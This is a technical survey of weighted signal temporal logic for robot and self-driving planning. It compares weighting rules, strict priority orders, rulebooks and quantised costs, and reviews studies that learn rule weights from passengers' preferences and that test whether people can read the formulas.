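| Robot's position | B's inequalities that hold | D's inequalities that hold | Equal weights | Weights 0.5 and 1 |
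|---|---|---|---|---|
| In B | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| In D | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Lower-left corner region | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Midway, at (0, 0) | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With weights of 0.5 and 1, the robot went to D, and the second optimisation moved it towards the middle of the region, where the margin is 2. The thesis also reports results for two unweighted controllers. One maximised plain robustness, so it violated both requirements as little as possible and left the robot in neither region. The other used partial satisfaction and sent the robot to B, which the thesis attributes to B coming first in the formula.

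Maximising weighted robustness would not have sent the robot to D either. Under both the normalised and the multiplying rule, the best position balances the weighted violations. With these weights, that position is about (−1.8, 1.8), a third of the way from the midpoint to D, so the robot would miss D by 3.7 and B by 7.3. The wSTL+ objective better matches what the designer wants in a task where stopping short of a region is useless. Maximising the weighted AGM score would also send the robot to D, because the score adds up violations instead of using only the worst one.

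However, the layout is again symmetrical, and the table shows a three-way tie under equal weights, which any extra weight on D would break. The thesis reports no run with the preference reversed or with one region harder to reach.

The tie with the corner region matters in practice. In a related test without weights, B and D again competed for the same time steps, and one version of the method kept the robot within D's range of x and B's range of y. Those ranges describe region A, where the robot had started, so it got the highest possible fraction without visiting B or D.

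Because the fraction counts steps instead of measuring margins, a change of units does not affect it, and the hidden weights discussed earlier disappear from the first optimisation. The drawback is that missing a region by a centimetre counts the same as missing it by a kilometre. On the two-lane road, if each rule either holds or fails at each step, the fraction equals 1 minus the size of the weighted AGM violation, so it ranks the car's options in the same order as the AGM score.

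### When a preference outranks the formula

The soft "or" can favour a plan that violates the formula over one that satisfies it. Suppose a robot has to stay in A for ten steps or in B for ten steps, with weights of 1 and 0.5. It can spend all ten steps in B but only six in A. If each region counts as a single item at each step, B scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and A scores 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The controller chooses A, although only B satisfies the formula. A sound weighted robustness would prevent this for any choice of weights.

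Cardona Calderon notes that the fraction can fall below 1 without a violation, simply because the robot took a less preferred option. The thesis provides a way to compute the true satisfaction fraction, but only after the optimiser has chosen the plan. A designer could avoid the problem by first solving for a plan that fully satisfies the formula, and turning to partial satisfaction only if none exists.

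A hard "and" is true if all its clauses hold or all of them fail, and a hard "always" is true if its requirement holds throughout or never holds. In the thesis, a hard "and" of two clauses that score −1 and −2 has a score of +1. Similarly, a robot that sits on an obstacle for the whole interval satisfies a hard "always avoid the obstacle". The optimisation gives this plan a fraction of 0, even though the plan satisfies the formula. In the thesis, a robot given a hard "and" over regions that don't overlap visited none of them.

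Weights inside a hard "and" have no effect on the fraction, because a weighted average of ones is always 1 and a weighted average of zeros is always 0. Weights matter in a hard "or", which requires exactly one alternative to hold. In one simulation with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the robot visited the preferred region while staying out of the two regions that overlapped it.

The thesis timed the method on random formulas with random weights. Plain STL was fastest, but partial satisfaction was faster with weights than without. The thesis suggests that this is because weights break ties, which lets the solver discard inferior plans sooner.

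### Requirements that start with an event

All these controllers measure time from a fixed start. *Geometric Controller Synthesis for Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic* (Malik, 2026) instead lets time limits run from an event, such as the moment a robot reaches a waypoint. Its language, weSTL+, uses the multiplying rule for weighted "and" and "or". It puts one weight on each soft requirement that starts with an event and none on individual time steps.

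"Soft" and "hard" have different meanings here. Malik's hard "and" is the ordinary unweighted "and", and the soft version has the same truth value, so neither allows partial satisfaction.

A requirement counts as true and scores +∞ until its event happens. After that, it scores its weight times the plain robustness. An "or" therefore scores +∞, whatever the weights, as long as the event for at least one of its alternatives hasn't happened. A controller that only maximised this score could do best by never triggering the event, so the formula has to include the event as a separate requirement.

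Malik instead uses a compiler to turn the formula into a set of modes, and the controller switches between them when the robot crosses a spatial boundary. Within each mode, the compiler replaces time limits with tighter spatial limits, so the controller does not use a clock while running. The method is deliberately conservative and may reject plans that the formula allows.

Two propositions explain why clocks cause problems. The first shows that if a controller tightens a safety limit over time and the measured clock jumps forward, the limit appears to tighten infinitely fast, and no bounded control input can keep up. The second shows that an MILP encoding of "eventually" has no feasible plan if a delay pushes the robot's arrival past the last step of the window. The encoding requires at least one binary variable in the window to be 1, but the late arrival forces them all to be 0. No choice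 of positive weights can make the problem feasible.

The soundness result for formulas without events counts a score of zero as satisfaction. This fails if the formula contains "not", because a predicate with a margin of 0 and its negation both score 0.

In simulation, a robot had to visit two waypoints and return to base while avoiding three fixed and three moving obstacles. Malik made the clock jump forward by 0.5 seconds, jump back by 0.8 seconds and freeze. Both clock-based controllers failed, while the event-based one completed the mission. The clock-based controllers used an unweighted formula, but according to the propositions they failed because of the clock, so the result is evidence for event-based timing rather than for weights.

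## Weights compared with strict priority orders

Suppose an "and" joins an important requirement with weight 10 to a minor requirement with weight 1, and a car has to break one of them. Under the normalised rule, breaking the important requirement by 0.1 scores 10/11 × −0.1 = −0.091, and breaking the minor requirement by 2 scores 1/11 × −2 = −0.182. The controller therefore breaks the important requirement. The multiplying rule gives −1 and −2, so the choice is the same.

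Whether a designer wants this depends on what a violation of 0.1 means. If the important rule is a speed limit, driving 0.1 metres per second too fast is a sensible way to avoid going 2 metres outside the lane. If the important rule forbids overlapping with a pedestrian, an overlap of 0.1 metres is a collision, and no improvement in lane keeping can justify it. A ratio of 100 would prevent this collision but not an overlap of 0.01 metres. Any finite ratio W prevents a violation of the important rule only if it is larger than 1/W times the violation of the minor rule.

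### Conflicting rules before wSTL

Linear temporal logic (LTL), the older language that STL extends, has no margins, so researchers needed other ways to measure how badly a plan breaks a rule. Two approaches, minimum-violation planning and maximum realizability, used numerical weights to do this, and Mehdipour and colleagues name both as predecessors of wSTL.

In minimum-violation planning, as *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines it, each rule has a penalty, and the planner minimises the penalties. The planner in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) instead maximises the total reward of the formulas it satisfies. With rewards of 3, 2 and 2, a robot gives up the first formula if that lets it satisfy the other two. With rewards of 4, 2 and 1, it never does, because 4 exceeds the other two combined. Each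 formula here either holds or fails, so doubling the reward at each rank always produces a strict priority order.

Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) combine weights with a strict priority order in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*. For each safety rule, they find the least time that must be cut from a trajectory for the rest to obey the rule, and multiply it by the rule's weight. They add these products within each class of rules, then compare trajectories by these sums, class by class in strict priority order. Reaching the goal takes priority over all the safety rules, which take priority over travel time.

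On the two-lane road, a designer could put avoiding the blocked area in a higher priority class than staying in the lane. The car would then go around the blocked area however long the detour took, which no fixed pair of wSTL weights can guarantee. It couldn't wait behind the area instead, because it must reach the goal.

Maximum realizability deals with systems that have to cope with whatever their environment does. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018), in *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, separate hard requirements, which must hold, from soft ones of the form "always φ", which can be satisfied to four degrees:

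- φ always holds.
- φ fails only finitely many times.
- φ keeps failing, but also keeps holding again.
- From some point on, φ may never hold.

In one example, a museum robot has to keep visiting a special exhibition and should never enter the staff office, but the key to the exhibition is in the office. Entering the office once is better than entering it repeatedly.

With n soft requirements, the strict order compares systems by how many requirements reach each degree or better, starting with the weakest degree above total failure. *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) proves that weights of n², n and 1 for the three degrees above failure, weakest first, reproduce this order. With two requirements, the weights are 4, 2 and 1. A system that meets both at the weakest degree scores 4 + 4 = 8, and one that meets one in full and the other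 not at all scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. In general, one more requirement reaching the weakest degree adds n², while the losses at the other two degrees are at most (n − 1)n + (n − 1) = n² − 1.

Such weights are easy to get wrong. The longer version also gives a formula for weighting soft requirements that the user has ranked, each with a list of relaxed forms. For two requirements with one relaxed form each, the printed formula gives weight 3 to the relaxed form of the first requirement and weight 1 to everything else. A system that meets the first requirement in full and misses the second entirely scores 4. A system that meets only the relaxed form of the first, but the second in full, scores 5, although the user's ranking puts it lower. Giving both forms of the first requirement weight 3 would correct the order, with scores of 6 and 5.

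### Rulebooks

A strict order must rank every pair of rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe rulebooks, which they used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules in which the designer can leave some pairs unranked. Each rule assigns each trajectory a violation score of zero or more. Trajectory x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If the designer ranks all the rules in a single line, the rulebook compares trajectories lexicographically.

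In one example, a car meets an obstacle and has four possible trajectories. Trajectory a stops at the obstacle, b squeezes past it inside the lane, and c and d cross the lane boundary to leave more space, with d taking the longer path. Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and path length lowest. If lane keeping and clearance have no ranking between them, b, c and d all beat a, and c beats d, but b is not comparable with c or d. Ranking lane keeping above clearance puts b first, and the opposite ranking puts c first. Censi and colleagues see the missing ranking as freedom for the implementer, but someone must still choose which trajectory the car follows.

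Two rules can also have equal rank. One trajectory then ranks above another only if it is no worse on either rule, and the designer may merge the two rules into a weighted sum. In a lane-change experiment near an intersection, Censi and colleagues add the penalty for changing lanes too late to a constant times the amount of turning, and the choice of constant changes the path. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes weighted planning in general as the case where all rules have equal rank. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which Mehdipour and Belta co-wrote, uses a strict order between classes and weighted Tchebycheff scores within them.

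nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. For full coverage of the road rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, Censi and colleagues estimate about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups. That is roughly 17 rules per group, and the ranking of the groups doesn't settle conflicts inside one.

### Why a strict order has no weights, and how rounding restores them

The usual way to optimise in strict order is to solve one problem per rule. The optimiser minimises the violation of the top rule, adds the result as a constraint, minimises the violation of the second rule, and so on. Optimising a single score would take only one run. But if violations can be any real number, no weighted sum reproduces the order in general, because some violation of the top rule is always small enough for a lower rule to outweigh it.

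No formula, however complicated, can combine real-valued violations of two rules into a single real-valued score that reproduces a strict priority order. Halder and colleagues cite this result, which is due to the economist Gérard Debreu and has a short proof. Suppose a score s(a, b) reproduces the order, where a and b are the violations of the top and second rules and lower scores are better. For each a, s(a, 0) is less than s(a, 1), so there is a gap between them. Gaps for different values of a can't overlap, because every outcome with the smaller a must score lower. Each gap contains a rational number, so every real number a would have its own rational number. There are more real numbers than rational numbers, so the score can't exist.

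Weights can reproduce a strict priority order if violations are rounded to whole-number levels. For example, if the second rule has levels 0 to 3, a weight of 4 on the top rule is enough, because improving the top rule by one level outweighs any change in the second. The LTL weights work for the same reason. Halder and colleagues note that equivalent weights also exist under special assumptions, such as linearity or convexity. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) approximates the strict order so that it can use gradient-based optimisation.

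Rounding lets weights reproduce a strict priority order when the weighted violations are added, but the normalised and multiplying wSTL rules don't add them. When an "and" fails, these rules take the score from the worst weighted violation. With weights of 4 and 1, violations of (1, 0) and (1, 3) both score −4 under the multiplying rule, although a strict order prefers the first. Larger weights don't help, because the violation of the top-priority requirement still determines the score alone. The weighted AGM score adds violations, so it could reproduce the order if its inputs were rounded first.

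### Quantisation and bit-shifting

Halder and colleagues object that weights depend heavily on the scenario, that people misread them, and that they often require normalised scores, which makes tuning much harder. They cite earlier work for these objections and don't test them. The longer detour on the two-lane road is an example of the first problem, the large multiplying weight on a satisfied clause is an example of the second, and the change of units is an example of the third.

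Their planner takes over when an ordinary planner and a program that repairs its plans have both failed to satisfy all the rules. A rule adds no penalty if it holds, and otherwise adds a penalty equal to the size of its negative robustness. Widening the margin on a rule that already holds therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, so a designer who wants extra space around people has to write the larger distance into the rule.

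The planner then rounds each cost to a level, a step called quantisation. Level 0 means no violation. The designer sets thresholds between the other levels, and the highest level has no upper limit. To combine the rules, the planner writes each level in binary and places the digits side by side, with the most important rule's digits on the left.

In the example with the broken-down vehicle, avoiding a collision comes first, then making progress, then staying in the lane. Their highest levels are 1, 6 and 3, which require one, three and two binary digits respectively.

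| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Binary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Passes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane, with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

Lower scores are better, so the car passes the vehicle and returns to its lane. Placing the digits side by side is the same as multiplying the levels by 32, 4 and 1 and adding the results. The method is therefore a weighted sum, but the number of levels determines the weights, so the designer doesn't have to choose them. In the paper's main driving experiments, 12 rules need 52 binary digits. The top rule therefore has 2⁵¹ (about two quadrillion) times the weight of the bottom one, a ratio that nobody would reach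 by tuning.

Rounding also changes some choices. The trajectory that gets furthest has a slightly lower progress cost than the one above it in the table, so a strict order on the raw costs would prefer it. Rounding puts both costs in the same level, so the choice depends on the lane rule. Halder and colleagues intend this effect. Without rounding, costs of 3.005 and 100 would rank ahead of costs of 3.006 and 2, because the difference of 0.001 on the first rule would override the much larger violation of the second.

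The effect of rounding was measured on a simple system with one variable and eight ranked rules, each about a different time step. In one example with five violation levels per rule, the rounded method violated the second rule more than necessary, which let it satisfy the third. The worst-case excess violation, averaged over the eight rules, was 0.9. Across 10,000 random versions of the problem, the average excess fell as the total number of levels rose from 8 to 160.

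### Measuring a violation

A ranking also needs a good measure for each rule. Under plain robustness, two cars that leave the lane by the same distance get the same score, even if only one of them comes back. Halder and colleagues' space-left-time robustness combines the depth of a violation with the time until it ends. The method therefore still has a weight inside each rule, w, which sets how much time counts relative to depth.

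They compare it with ten other measures, none of which weights clauses unequally. One test uses 21 hand-drawn trajectories at each of two moments during the overtaking manoeuvre to check whether the lane score distinguishes them. The last column gives the average time for one planning step across 1,750 driving scenarios.

| Measure | What it reflects | Tells the trajectories apart | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
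| Space (plain robustness) | Worst margin | No | 355 |
| Left-time, right-time, combined-time | Time for which the predicate keeps its truth value | No | 369–377 |
| Duration | Share of steps in violation | No | 357 |
| Duration-severity | Average violation | Yes | 356 |
| Smooth | Smoothed worst margin | Poorly at the second moment | 360 |
| AGM, "new", power mean | Various averages | Yes | 357–384 |
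| Space-left-time | Depth plus remaining duration | Yes | 377 |

Several averages do as well as the new measure here. Halder and colleagues object that averages also mix different clauses of a formula. If one clause fails by 100 and another holds by 0.1, the power mean gives −50, which understates the failure. Their measure combines depth and time only within a predicate and keeps the plain minimum and maximum everywhere else.

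### The driving experiments

The main tests use CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenarios for motion planners. The 12 rules are ranked, with the car's physical limits and collision avoidance at the top. Making way for ambulances, keeping a safe distance and staying in the lane rank lower, and comfort and the schedule come last. The top two rules have a single violation level, and the other ten have 31 each. The planner plans 3 seconds ahead by sampling random control inputs, shifting its plan towards those with low costs, and narrowing the search over 20 rounds.

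In one scenario, the car has to turn left at a busy intersection while an ambulance approaches from behind. The car moves right to let the ambulance pass, returns to its lane and starts to cross. An impatient driver then cuts in front, and the car brakes hard before following that driver through. Halder and colleagues judge this behaviour reasonable. When they planned the same scenario with combined-time robustness, the car drove off the road and didn't return to its lane.

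One test compared optimising a single score with optimising one rule at a time on 1,750 scenarios. The rule-by-rule method found no feasible solution in 51.3% of them. In the rest, both methods found nearly equally good solutions, but the single-score method took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the rule-by-rule method. The high failure rate is partly due to the implementation, which enforces each earlier result by discarding every sampled trajectory that falls short of it.

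They also ran five other optimisers on the same score, with roughly the same number of samples. Their own optimiser matched or beat random shooting in 93.1% of scenarios, simulated annealing in 83.5%, CMA-ES in 77.2%, differential evolution in 75.0% and the driving planner Frenetix in 74.2%.

The experiments show that the method computes a strict order quickly and that the resulting driving looks sensible. None of the baselines was a weighted planner, so the experiments don't show that one would have driven worse. Testing that would require tuning a weighted score on some of the scenarios, then counting how often in the remaining scenarios it breaks a higher-priority rule in favor of a lower-priority one.

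### The case for weights

Under a strict order, lower rules matter only when the higher ones tie. In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, a car is driving at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and it can't stop in time. With one rule for all collisions, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. If avoiding collisions that are its own fault ranks above avoiding other collisions, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side, even though it has less room to brake.

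The second choice means a faster impact, and under the ranking, any increase in speed is acceptable if it avoids being at fault. A designer who cares about both fault and injury would instead need a weight that, for example, counts fault as equivalent to 2 metres per second of impact speed.

Strict orders also have numbers to tune. For the ten rules with 31 levels, Halder and colleagues set an upper cost by hand because the rules measure different quantities, and they leave automatic normalisation to future work. They also choose the number of levels and set w to 15. These numbers can change the outcome even when the ranking of the rules stays the same. Suppose two trajectories have progress costs of 5.5 and 6.5, and the second stays closer to its lane. With thresholds at 5 and 7, they tie on progress and the second wins, but adding a threshold at 6 makes the first win.

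A designer can choose a ranking to fit a controller. Each of the three options on the two-lane road is best under some choice of weights, and also under any ranking that puts the rule it breaks last. But a ranking is easier to check. A list with collision avoidance at the bottom is obviously wrong, whereas weights of 1, 1 and 1 look reasonable, even though they also led the car to drive into the obstruction.

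Thresholds also affect the top rule less than weights do. If collision avoidance comes first and has a single violation level, no threshold on any rule can cause a trajectory with a collision to rank above a collision-free one.

People still often want graded trade-offs. Halder et al. themselves treat speeding by 0.5 and by 1 kilometre per hour as practically the same, and speeding by 10 as much worse. Reyes Castro et al. and Censi et al. both allow weights between rules of the same rank. A designer could then rank avoiding collisions with pedestrians above everything else and use weights to trade off slight speeding against lane keeping. The weights within a rank would still have to be chosen, and Mehdipour et al. proposed learning them instead of setting them by hand.

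## Learning weights from people's choices between pairs

Most passengers can watch two drives and pick the one they would rather sit through, even though few could put a number on how much a metre of clearance matters to them compared with a lower speed. In their 2023 paper, Karagulle and colleagues use these choices between drives to set the weights. An engineer writes the formula from the traffic rules and keeps it fixed, so the passenger's choices affect only the weights.

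### From answers to weights

Each answer "I prefer A to B" becomes a requirement that A's weighted score exceed B's. The learner searches for one set of positive weights that meets all these requirements under the multiplying rule.

Suppose the formula is an "and" of two clauses, one about distance from a pedestrian and one about speed. Drive A has a distance margin of 3 and a speed margin of 1, and drive B has a margin of 2 on both. B has the higher unweighted score, 2 to 1. If a passenger prefers A, the weights must make min(3w_d, w_s) greater than min(2w_d, 2w_s), which happens only if the speed weight w_s is more than twice the distance weight w_d. The speed clause therefore gets the larger weight, as the lane clause did in the cyclist example, even though the passenger may well have chosen A for its extra distance.

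Suppose the same passenger also prefers a drive with margins of 3 and 3 to one with margins of 4 and 1. The speed weight must then be less than three times the distance weight. The two answers together limit the ratio to between 2 and 3, and every ratio in that range fits them equally well.

People contradict themselves, and a given formula can't represent every preference, so there may be no weights that match every answer. Karagulle and colleagues therefore maximise the number of pairs that the weighted score ranks as the person did.

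### Gradient search and random sampling

With 35 answers, that number can take only 36 values. A slight change in the weights usually leaves it the same, which gives a gradient method nothing to follow. Karagulle and colleagues replace each pair's contribution with a smooth penalty,

1 / (1 + e^(M(r_A − r_B − ε))),

where r_A is the score of the preferred drive and r_B that of the rejected one. M is a large number, and ε is a small one (0.01) that keeps near-ties from counting as correct. With M = 100, for example, the penalty is 0.02 if the preferred drive leads by 0.05, and almost 1 if it trails by 0.05. A second term discourages the weights from growing far beyond their starting size.

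The smooth version still has flat stretches. If the preferred drive scores 0.5 below the other, the penalty curve is already flat, so a badly misordered pair barely influences the search. The soft minimum and maximum are also so sharp that each score responds only to the weights above the one predicate that determines it. Karagulle and colleagues started the search from eleven points, ten random and one that gives the plain score. The search worked on their first formula but took much longer than the alternative, and on the second it was too slow to converge.

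The alternative is to draw 1,000 sets of weights at random, each weight between 0 and 1, and keep the set that orders the most pairs correctly. In the two-clause example, one draw in twelve has a ratio between 2 and 3, so about 83 of the 1,000 would fit both answers. More generally, if some weights order every pair correctly, slightly different weights do too, so the weights that work fill a region, and a random draw can land in it.

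Sampling assumes that few people have extreme priorities, because only about one draw in 200 gives the speed clause more than 100 times the weight of the distance clause. Neither method is certain to find the best weights. Karagulle and colleagues solved this problem in 2025 with exact optimisation.

### Two driving scenes

In the first scene of the 2023 paper, a car approaches a stop sign. In the second, a pedestrian is on a crossing, and the car may either stop or slow down enough to let her pass. Karagulle and colleagues simulated 100 rule-abiding trajectories for each scene and made 50 pairs, leaving out pairs whose trajectories were too similar to tell apart. Eight people aged 25 to 35, six men and two women, chose the trajectory they preferred in each pair. The researchers randomly split each person's answers ten times into 35 for training and 15 for testing.

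They compared the weighted formula with two general-purpose models. Both take as input the strength of a drive's signals in five frequency bands and the drive's plain robustness. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, gives each drive a value v, a weighted sum of these features, and predicts that a person picks A over B with probability e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B)). The other is a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary between "A preferred" and "B preferred". The table gives the average share of pairs that each method predicted correctly.

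| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Pedestrian, training | Pedestrian, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula, random sampling | 81.2% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Weighted formula, gradient search | 80.2% | 72.4% | – | – |
| Bradley–Terry | 82.7% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 78.9% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

At the stop sign, the weighted formula's lead of 0.3 percentage points over the support vector machine is about four of the 1,200 test predictions, which reuse only 400 answers. In the pedestrian scene, the lead is about 32 predictions. The formula therefore predicts choices about as well as the general-purpose models, and perhaps slightly better in the pedestrian scene.

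The training figures are weak evidence by themselves. If 1,000 people each guessed 35 answers by tossing a coin, the best of them would typically get about 27 right, or 77%. Sets of weights resemble one another more than coin tosses do, so sampling is less able to fit noise, but picking the best of 1,000 still inflates the training accuracy. The test figures don't have this problem. The stop-sign formula has three timed operators, so even a 12-step recording would give it more weights than there are training answers. Accuracy still dropped only 4 points between training and test, which suggests that sampling didn't overfit badly.

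### Weighted and plain scores

A model can predict people's choices well even if its learned weights contribute little. The most direct check is to rank the same pairs by plain robustness, without learning. Karagulle and colleagues plot this comparison for four of the eight participants and conclude that sampling weights improves on plain robustness. They don't include plain robustness in their averages for all eight.

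An earlier draft, *A Preference Learning Approach to Develop Safe and Personalizable Autonomous Vehicles* by Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, offers some indirect evidence. It has four participants and gives the general-purpose models only frequency features. The published version doubles the number of participants, groups the frequencies into bands and adds plain robustness as a feature.

| Test accuracy | Draft | Published |
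|---|---|---|
| Stop sign: random sampling | 71% | 77.0% |
| Stop sign: Bradley–Terry | 58% | 75.7% |
| Stop sign: support vector machine | 66% | 76.7% |
| Pedestrian: random sampling | 81% | 91.4% |
| Pedestrian: Bradley–Terry | 78% | 88.4% |
| Pedestrian: support vector machine | 80% | 88.7% |

Sampling gained 6 points at the stop sign with no change of method, presumably because of the new participants. The other two models gained 18 and 11 points. Their extra gain could mean that plain robustness already captures much of what people like at a stop sign, though the frequency bands may also have helped. In the pedestrian scene, all three methods gained about the same, so there is no sign of such an effect there. The weighted formula's clear advantage at the stop sign in the draft depended on the other two models having poorer features.

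### Pairs with a rule-breaking drive

Karagulle and colleagues also tested whether each method ranks a lawful drive above an unlawful one. They simulated 100 drives that break the stop-sign rule and paired each with a lawful drive. The test used one participant's answers and only the stop-sign scene.

After training on only the 50 lawful pairs, the weighted formula ranked the lawful drive higher in all 100 test pairs. The Bradley–Terry model did so in 40% and the support vector machine in 31%, both below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then added 50 of the mixed pairs to the training data and tested on the other 50. The Bradley–Terry model rose to 87% and the support vector machine to 100%.

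The weighted formula's 100% follows from soundness. Any positive weights, even random ones, would have produced it, and so would the plain score. The same effect appears in the training figures. The weighted formula ordered 92% of the 50 lawful pairs correctly, or 46 pairs. Adding 50 pairs that it can't get wrong makes 96 out of 100, which matches the paper's 96%.

A general-purpose model could match this result if its designer first checked each drive against the formula and used the model only to compare drives that both satisfy it or both violate it. The test shows that this check is necessary, because neither model learned from lawful examples alone to avoid breaking the rule. A weighted formula has the check built in, and an optimiser can use the formula directly to plan a drive.

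### Inconsistent answers

Karagulle and colleagues asked the stop-sign questions twice to see how reliable the answers were. All the methods predicted the test answers less accurately for participants who were less consistent.

People's inconsistency limits how accurately any method can predict their choices. If a person's two answers to the same question vary independently and match 68% of the time, no model can predict more than 80% of that person's answers on average. If they match 90% of the time, the limit is about 95%. A test accuracy of 77% could therefore be close to the limit for one participant and well below it for another, so an average over participants understates how well the methods do on people with settled preferences.

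Fatigue may add to the inconsistency. Karagulle and colleagues report that even 50 pairs could be overwhelming.

### Choosing the next question

*Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, 2024) presents the group's next method, which needs at most a dozen questions. The method draws a list of random candidate weights and treats them as equally likely at first. After each answer, it raises the probability of the candidates that predicted the answer and lowers the probability of the rest.

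They use the Bradley–Terry formula, with the weighted score as a drive's value. If one candidate scores A above B by 0.575, it predicts that the person will choose A with probability 0.64. A second candidate that scores B above A by the same amount predicts A with probability 0.36. If the two candidates were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities become 0.64 and 0.36 when the person chooses A. Reaching 99% would take eight such answers, all favouring the same candidate.

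The learner next asks about the pair whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about the candidates. An answer nearly halves the list when the likely candidates are evenly split over which option the person will choose and each makes a firm prediction. It gives no information if they all predict the same choice with the same confidence. The questions end when one candidate reaches 99% probability or the limit is reached.

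The overall size of the weights doesn't affect a ranking, but here it affects the predicted consistency of people's answers. Multiplying all the outermost weights by ten raises a lead of 0.575 to 5.75 and a probability of 0.64 to 0.997. Karagulle and colleagues scale the weights so that every candidate assigns a probability of at least 1 − u to the answer it ranks higher, and set u to 0.36 for their human study. When they set u close to zero in simulations, a single contrary answer nearly eliminated a candidate. The remaining candidates all matched the answers so far and were about equally likely, and the one the learner returned did poorly on other pairs.

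The paper also proves that the chosen weights agree with the candidate that best matches the person on at least a fraction 1 − ln(1 − u)/ln(u) of the questions asked. With u = 0.36, this is 56%, little better than guessing. The proof assumes that the best candidate matches every answer, but there may be no such candidate if the person answers inconsistently.

Simulations give a better idea of how the method performs. Karagulle and colleagues picked hidden weights from the list, used them to answer the questions, and repeated this 100 times in each of two scenes, a pedestrian crossing and an overtaking manoeuvre. The method needed a median of 10 questions in both, compared with 25.5 and 24 when it chose questions at random. When the hidden weights weren't on the list, the chosen weights agreed with them on 88% of all pairs at the crossing and 83% in the overtaking scene. They differed on the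 remaining pairs even though the simulated answers also came from a weighted score.

### Eleven people in a simulator

For the human study, professional racing drivers drove each scene in a simulator after brief instructions such as "aggressive" or "cautious". This gave 17 lawful drives per scene. Eleven participants then sat in the driver's seat, watched two drives at a time with optional replays, and answered up to 12 questions per scene. Karagulle and colleagues discarded one participant's overtaking data, which left 21 cases.

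Three more questions tested the learned weights by comparing the participant's top-ranked drive in turn with the lowest-ranked drive, the median drive and a randomly chosen one. The weights matched 94% of the earlier answers and 79% of the new ones (50 of 63).

In 17 of the cases, the chosen weights reached the 99% confidence threshold and matched 86% of the new answers. In the other four, they matched 6 out of 12, no better than guessing. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning, and a car could keep its default behaviour for a passenger whose answers don't clearly favour any candidate.

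The three test questions check the top of the ranking, which matters most for a controller, but they don't show that the weights are specific to each participant. If most people like the same smooth drive, weights learned from one participant would also pass another's test. Karagulle and colleagues could rule this out by testing each participant on someone else's weights and on the plain score. They do report that the learned rankings differ between people. For example, two of the drives keep similar distances from the pedestrian, yet one participant's weights rank them second and eleventh, while another's rank them thirteenth and fifth. With so few answers per person, some of that difference may come from which candidates happened to be on the list.

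The formulas in this study contain clauses that hardly constrain the car. The crossing formula requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian and come to a full stop. It also limits acceleration to at most 10 and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to at most 30. Any reasonable drive meets both limits. Karagulle and colleagues explain that they included these clauses to add weights, so that the formula could capture more preferences. The overtaking formula has three such clauses.

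This is the clearest case in the literature of adding parameters to fit people's choices better, but the parameters refer to something passengers can feel. Suppose a car comes no closer than 5 metres to the pedestrian and accelerates at up to 4. Its distance margin is 3 and its acceleration margin is 6, so distance sets the unweighted score. If the distance clause keeps a weight of 1 and the acceleration clause gets a weight below ½, acceleration sets the score instead, and accelerating harder lowers it. The extra clause lets the formula represent a preference for gentle driving that the traffic rule leaves out. However, it also gives the learner more ways to fit answers that have nothing to do with comfort, and the study includes no version without these clauses for comparison.

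### Reading formulas and weights

Researchers often justify weighted formulas by saying that people can read them, unlike neural networks. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this for formulas without weights. They showed 62 people the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL formula that constrains the blue team's plans. The participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the formula wins, some of these plans lose, or no plan can satisfy it.

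On average, participants got 45% of 30 questions right. Half of the formulas were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", getting most of the valid formulas right but most of the formulas that allowed blue to lose wrong. Siu and colleagues suspect that many looked for one winning plan and stopped there, instead of looking for a losing one.

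Translating the symbols into English or drawing the formula as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods, the field STL comes from, scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claim formal specifications are interpretable, and found none that had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

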